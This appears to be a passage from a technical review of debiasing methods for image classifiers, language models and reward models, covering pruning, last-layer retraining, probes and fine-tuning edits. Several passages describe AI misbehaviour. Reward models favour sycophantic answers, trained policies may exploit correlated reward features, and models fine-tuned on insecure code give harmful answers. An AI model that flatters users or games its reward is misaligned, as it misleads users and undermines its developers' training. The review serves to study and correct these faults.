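*Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) introduces BISE, a method that removes parts of the encoder without changing the remaining weights. BISE learns an on–off switch for each neuron or image filter by minimising a loss that gives rare groups more weight, plus a penalty when an additional classifier can predict the spurious feature from the representation. Unlike a new output layer, this can prevent the encoder from computing some of the spurious information.

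On CivilComments, pruning with BISE raised worst-group accuracy from 59.6% to 80.4%. LaBonte and colleagues reached the same accuracy by retraining only the output layer on held-out data with balanced classes, although the two studies differ in other ways. BISE's result depended on using validation data to choose the best set of switches. With the final set instead, accuracy was 67.9%.

In a test on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, giving rare groups more weight raised accuracy from 91.9% to 96.0%. Adding the penalty on readable bias raised it only to 96.1%, though it let the method prune slightly more of the network. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from reweighting the examples rather than from trying to hide the background colour.

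BISE normally needs labels for the spurious feature throughout the training set. It can instead use labels inferred from a network trained for a single epoch, but this lowered its accuracy on CelebA from 89.7% to 87.5%. It also works poorly against several biases at once. On digits with two colour biases, it raised accuracy only from 5.2% to 7.7% when both colours were misleading. De Moura Matos and colleagues point out that pruning can't help if the original network doesn't contain a less biased subnetwork.

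## Does the repair carry over to language models and reward models?

When a language model is used as a classifier, retraining its output layer works the same way as it does for an image classifier. Models that write text are a harder case because they use the same output layer for every task, and a wrong answer can start many layers earlier.

### Three kinds of output layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes a vector for every token. A classifier built on a language model takes the last layer's vector for one token and applies an output layer of the same form as an image classifier's, W h(x) + b. The BERT models for MultiNLI and CivilComments were classifiers of this kind, and DFR raised their worst-group accuracy too.

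A reward model gives a prompt and a response a single score, r = w·h + b, meant to measure how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train other language models. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, describe the usual training data, which consists of pairs of responses where a person chose the better one. The model's probability that people prefer response A to response B is

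P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With a linear output layer, the difference in reward between responses A and B, r(A) − r(B), equals w·(h(A) − h(B)), because the constant b cancels out. Retraining that layer on a frozen encoder is therefore logistic regression on the difference between the two representations. To apply DFR against a preference for long responses, someone could retrain the layer on pairs in which the longer response is better half the time.

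A text generator has a row of output weights for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 rows, and it applies them each time it writes a token. If it has to answer "True" or "False", the relative probability of the two answers depends on (w_True − w_False)·h, so retraining those two rows could correct the answers. But it would also change how likely the model is to write "True" in every other text. Balancing the data is also a problem, because groups are easy to define for one question but not for everything a model might write.

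The model also produces its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt, while the text it is judging comes earlier in the prompt. Information about that text has to reach the last position through many layers. The readout, the computation that turns represented information into an answer, can therefore go wrong long before the output layer.

### Answers that are worse than guessing

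Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, studied such a failure in six open-weight models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Each came in two versions: a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and a post-trained one, which its developers had turned into an assistant. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Laubrock scored each text by log P("AI") − log P("human"), using the model's probabilities for the two answers, and measured how well the scores separated the two kinds of text:

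d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here z converts the AUC, the chance that an AI text scores higher than a human one, to the matching point on a standard normal curve. The AI text scores higher in 50% of pairs when d′ is 0 (the chance level), in 76% when d′ is 1, and in 92% when d′ is 2. A negative d′ means human texts tend to score as more AI-like than AI texts.

The table compares linear probes, fitted two thirds of the way through each network, with the models' own answers to the same prompt.

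| Texts | Probes, median | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The probes did well on every kind of text, while the answers were often at or below chance. Changing b can't repair a negative d′, because it shifts every text's score by the same amount and so doesn't change their order. Laubrock produced a similar shift by changing the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. Raising it from 20% to 80% moved the balance of answers towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, but changed d′ by only 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction.

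For larger models, the problem may simply be the threshold for labelling a message as AI. In a pilot with four commercial models, none labelled more than 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings tended to rank AI-written messages above human-written ones, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so a different threshold would have helped. The smallest of the four, GPT-5.4-mini, tended to rank them the other way round.

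The probe scores show that ordinary cues of wording and style were available inside the models, but not that the models had a general concept of AI authorship. A classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, better than the typical probe, and was almost perfect on the other two sets. No single direction worked for every kind of text. In the two Gemma 3 models, probes that Laubrock fitted to the newspaper segments had a median d′ of −0.46 on the chat messages, because features typical of AI in the newspaper segments were typical of people in the chat messages.

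### Where the readout changed

Post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average, though the change varied considerably between models and prompts. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, whose developers published a version from each stage of post-training, the drop on textbook summaries came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations.

If that stage had damaged the output layer, restoring the fine-tuned model's old output layer should have undone the drop. Laubrock tested this by model stitching, joining layers from the two versions without any map between them. Swapping only the final normalisation and output layer, or only the input embeddings, left d′ within 0.05 of the unmodified model's in 15 of 16 cases.

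Exchanging early layers had a far larger effect. The table shows Apertus, which has 32 layers, on textbook summaries.

| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

Eight base layers were enough to restore the model's ability to tell the texts apart, even when the layers above them were fine-tuned. In OLMo 2, using the first 16 base layers raised d′ from −0.50 to −0.01, about the same as its base model but still at chance.

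Some of these hybrids behaved unlike either original model. The hybrid in the last row of the table did much worse than the fine-tuned model, while the one that combined only the first fine-tuned layer with 31 base layers scored 0.73, better than the base model. Stitching therefore shows that the early weights can transfer the difference to the other network, but not that the early layers compute it.

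Activation patching located the difference more precisely. At layer 16 of both models, copying the vectors for the judged text from one version to the other had no effect, but copying the vectors for the question and answer cue that follow the text transferred the whole difference. In the lower layers of Apertus, the text's vectors accounted for up to 64% of the difference.

Probes fitted to one version and applied unchanged to the other support the same account. At the positions of the judged text, their d′ fell by at most 0.15, averaged across models. At the last position, it fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. The small drop at the text positions is weaker evidence than it seems, because many probes on the newspaper and textbook texts were already at the highest d′ that the number of texts allowed, so a moderate loss of information would not have shown up. It could have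 shown up on the chat messages, but there d′ fell by no more than 0.16 in any model.

Post-training had therefore changed the readout, but almost none of the fault lay in the output layer. A new output layer could still help, because newly fitted probes could read authorship at the last position, though in four of the six models less well than before on at least one set of texts. A linear classifier fitted there for this one question could do much better than the model's own answers. However, it would only bypass the fault, so the model would still misjudge authorship whenever it answered in its own words.

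### Negated statements

The German texts can't be published, so Laubrock repeated the study with public data, asking whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. This time, post-training improved the answers. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, before and after post-training. With 748 pairs of statements, the highest possible d′ was 4.54.

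| | Probe, base model | Base model's answers | Answers after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.36 |
| Apertus | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 3.77 |

The two weak base models may have responded to whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not". A probe fitted to statements without negation showed this pattern in both models, with a d′ on negated statements of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe had a positive d′.

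In OLMo 2, the repair came mostly from layers 9 to 16. Combining the base model's first 8 layers with the fine-tuned model's upper layers kept the improvement, but taking the first 16 layers from the base model removed it.

Patching showed that fine-tuning had changed OLMo 2's representation of the statement itself. Copying only the statement's vectors at layer 12 from the fine-tuned model into the base model transferred 82% of the improvement. The base model's upper layers could use the new vectors without retraining. The share was still 75% when the question came after the statement, so the change didn't depend on the model processing the question first. In Apertus and two Gemma 3 models, the same patching transferred at most 19% to 45% of the improvement.

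A probe at the last position would have missed this change, because it was already perfect on the base model.

### Two thousand labels

Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data to find out why one judgment improved and the other got worse. OLMo 2's roughly 939,000 fine-tuning conversations included 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false, and none to judge authorship. This fits the idea that a model learns a valid readout only for the kinds of questions it was trained on, but the evidence is correlational.

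To test the idea, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, either alone or together with about 2,000 authorship judgments of news articles. The method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), trains small matrices added to a network's existing weights. Laubrock added them only to the attention and feed-forward layers, so the output layer stayed unchanged. The table shows the d′ of the answers.

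| Test texts | No judgments | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles like those in training | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels made the news judgments almost perfect and also improved judgments of newspaper and textbook texts from other AI systems. On chat messages, the same training made the answers less accurate than chance, although probes could still identify authorship about as well as before (1.32 after training, compared with 1.42 before).

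The model had apparently learned to use cues that identify AI-written news. Laubrock fitted a probe for news authorship to the base model and applied it to the 300 chat messages. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Training on correct labels can therefore produce a readout that fails on other data, much as training on correctly labelled bird photographs can teach a network to rely on water.

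The experiment doesn't explain the original decline. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone barely changed the answers, whereas OLMo 2's official fine-tuning, which used far more data and updated all the weights, had made them worse on newspaper and textbook texts. The results also come from fairly small models, and the detailed tracing covers only two to four of them.

### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

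Earlier work on much smaller models had also found abilities that survived fine-tuning but no longer showed in the output. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) trained networks to count how often the letter "a" appeared in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a network could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one.

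Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper. When the pretraining data contained little practice at counting "b" and the fine-tuning used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the original counting. Linear probes could also still recover the number of "a"s from the fine-tuned network. Both results are less clear at a higher learning rate, which can damage the original ability.

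Jain and colleagues then tried to remove an ability from language models trained on simple children's stories. The models had learned to write plot twists, and the researchers fine-tuned them further to discourage this. They then trained the models to write twists again and compared them with a model that had never been trained on any. The table shows the share of stories with a twist, for the removal method that worked best at a low learning rate.

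| Training steps on twists | Ability trained away | Never learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 81% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at the start, but the first recovered much faster. The percentages seem to be based on 16 stories, so only the large difference at 300 steps means much.

The wrappers that Jain and colleagues could locate were in the second half of the network, while Laubrock traced the changed authorship judgments to early layers. Neither study showed that the change was confined to the output layer. The location probably depends on the task and the training, and researchers can't assume it in advance.

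### Correcting a reward model

Reward models are better suited to an output-layer repair, since one linear layer produces the score. They also need correcting. *SteerRM* (2026) cites a benchmark on which many reward models performed close to chance once its designers controlled for response style.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested a simple correction on five reward models. To find a direction for length, for example, they subtracted the average final vector of concise correct answers from that of verbose correct answers and scaled the result to length 1. They then removed this direction, p, from every vector before computing the reward, as a single round of INLP would. If the output layer is linear, this is the same as leaving the vectors alone and replacing the weights w with

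w − (w·p) p

The correction is therefore an output-layer repair, but a more limited one than DFR. It sets the weight along one direction to zero and doesn't refit the others.

The next table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct maths answer to an incorrect one. The verbose answers averaged 477 words, and the other two kinds averaged fewer than 190.

| Reward model | Concise answers, before and after | Verbose answers, before and after |
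|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, favoured long answers. The newer models favoured short ones, probably because their developers had overcorrected for length in the training data. Removing the direction reduced both biases, though the change for Skywork-Llama-8B wasn't significant. DeBERTa then scored slightly below chance, so it seems to have relied on little except length. Removing a misleading cue doesn't give the encoder an ability it lacks, as in the toy example where the bird reading was poor.

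The correction also reduced the penalty for expressing uncertainty. Beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" had lowered accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and after the correction no model lost more than 1.8 points. But a good reward model should prefer a direct correct answer to a hesitant one, and the correction weakened this preference from 100% to 59.9% on maths questions that Skywork-Llama-8B could answer.

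The results were mixed for position bias, a preference for answers at certain places in a list. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points for DeBERTa but stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork-Llama-8B.

These corrections did little harm overall. The length correction lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to new maths questions, which is closer to how developers use such models. There, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

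### Biases that a single direction doesn't capture

The correction did not work well on sycophancy, the tendency to favour responses that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to each question and found a direction that separated agreement from disagreement. The table shows their results averaged over four datasets. The first column covers questions the reward model gets right by itself but where the user suggests a wrong answer. The second covers questions it gets wrong by itself but where the user suggests the right answer.

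| Reward model | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% → 64.4% | 43.5% → 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% → 34.8% | 47.3% → 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% → 18.3% | 43.6% → 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% → 50.1% | 81.8% → 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% → 24.5% | 39.2% → 26.5% |

In all five models, helpful agreement fell by more than harmful agreement. The direction reflects agreement whether or not the user is right, so removing it affects both. A better correction would count agreement in a response's favour only when the suggestion is correct. A linear layer can't do this unless the encoder already computes the interaction between agreement and correctness.

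Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depended on how closely a response matched the style of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.37 for one combination. Their evidence that style is hard to remove is that deleting one direction didn't consistently make style harder for a probe to detect, although the same method usually brought probes for length or uncertainty close to chance.

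Fein and colleagues didn't refit the output weights on balanced pairs, so none of this shows that DFR would fail on sycophancy. Other work changes more of the model. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that training a reward model with an explicit debiasing objective made it less likely to favor flattering but wrong responses.

Ng and colleagues reverse the order of last-layer retraining by first learning a representation without the spurious information and then training the reward model on it. They prove that this is possible under certain conditions, using either a measurement of the spurious feature or data from several people whose preferences differ. Data from several people can't remove a bias they all share. The method that uses a measurement keeps only features that are independent of the spurious one. If the spurious feature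 is length and better responses really do tend to be longer, this method, like concept erasure, could discard some of what makes them better.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that if training can no longer raise the reward by making responses longer, it may raise it through correlated features instead, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. A similar problem appeared on UrbanCars when researchers corrected for only one of two cues. A correction therefore needs testing on both the reward model and the language model trained on its rewards.

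### Ablating concepts during fine-tuning

Some repairs act on the whole network. One is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which is meant to prevent a model from learning the wrong lesson during fine-tuning (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025, *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*).

1. Fine-tune the model normally and look for directions in its activations that correspond to unwanted concepts. The researchers find candidates with sparse autoencoders or by principal component analysis of the change in activations, then read the texts that activate each one most strongly.
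2. Start again from the original model and fine-tune it on the same data, removing those directions from the activations throughout training.
3. Use the resulting model normally, without removing anything.

As with Du and colleagues' averaged representations, if a feature is always zero in training, its weight does not change. The method should therefore prevent new reliance on a concept but not remove reliance that the original model already had.

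One test used models trained to write insecure code, which are known to sometimes start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. CAFT reduced the rate of such answers 18-fold in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 6-fold in a Mistral model with 24 billion, and both could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples didn't explain the improvement, since CAFT models gave fewer harmful answers at the same level of insecure code.

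Other tests used multiple-choice questions in which a misleading cue matched the correct answer throughout the training data. In one, the model had to choose a grammatically correct pronoun, but gender and profession were perfectly correlated. When kh4dien and colleagues reversed the correlation, accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was sometimes almost 0%, and CAFT raised it to almost 100% in some cases. CAFT, like SHIFT, can therefore help when the training data contains no counterexamples for DFR to balance.

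The method failed when the researchers couldn't find separate directions for two similar grammatical concepts. The model may also represent a concept in another way after they remove its main direction. kh4dien and colleagues expect that training on examples of the desired behaviour would usually work better when such examples are available.

### Removing part of the fine-tuning update

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, edit the weights after fine-tuning instead. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into a sum of simple parts, using singular value decomposition:

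ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction, vᵢ, and adds to one output direction, uᵢ, with strength σᵢ. Sun and Troitskii keep only the strongest parts and add their sum to the original weights, which needs no further training.

The experiments tested three language models on four text datasets and measured the gap in accuracy between examples that fit the spurious correlation and examples that contradict it. The table shows the largest reduction in this gap that lowered accuracy by less than 2 points.

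| Model | CivilComments | MultiNLI | FEVER | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 68% | 41% | 42% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 42% | 23% | 34% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 45% | 44% | 38% |

The gap shrank in all 12 cases, with only 5% to 20% of the parts kept. The abstract reports reductions of up to fivefold on CivilComments, but the largest reduction in these results is 68%, or about threefold. Truncation uses no group labels, but Sun and Troitskii chose how many parts to keep by measuring the gap on group-balanced data. Someone without such data might choose a worse setting.

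Sun and Troitskii suggest that fine-tuning puts the main task in the strongest parts of the update and weaker regularities, including many spurious ones, in the rest. On CivilComments, keeping the strongest parts worked better than keeping the weakest or a random selection, which supports the idea that strength matters. But removing most of an update also moves the model back towards its original weights, and if the original model was less biased, that alone would narrow the gap. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

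In one test, Sun and Troitskii added a marker to every negative film review in the training data and to none of the positive ones. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 51% on balanced reviews, compared with about 88% for the original model. Keeping 5% of the parts raised accuracy to 87%, but mostly by undoing the fine-tuning.

They also truncated the update in only some layers. For the smallest model on CivilComments, truncating it in just the second half of the network gave much of the benefit. For the largest model on the same data, no subset they tried worked nearly as well as truncating it in every layer, which suggests that the model's reliance on the spurious feature was spread across the network.
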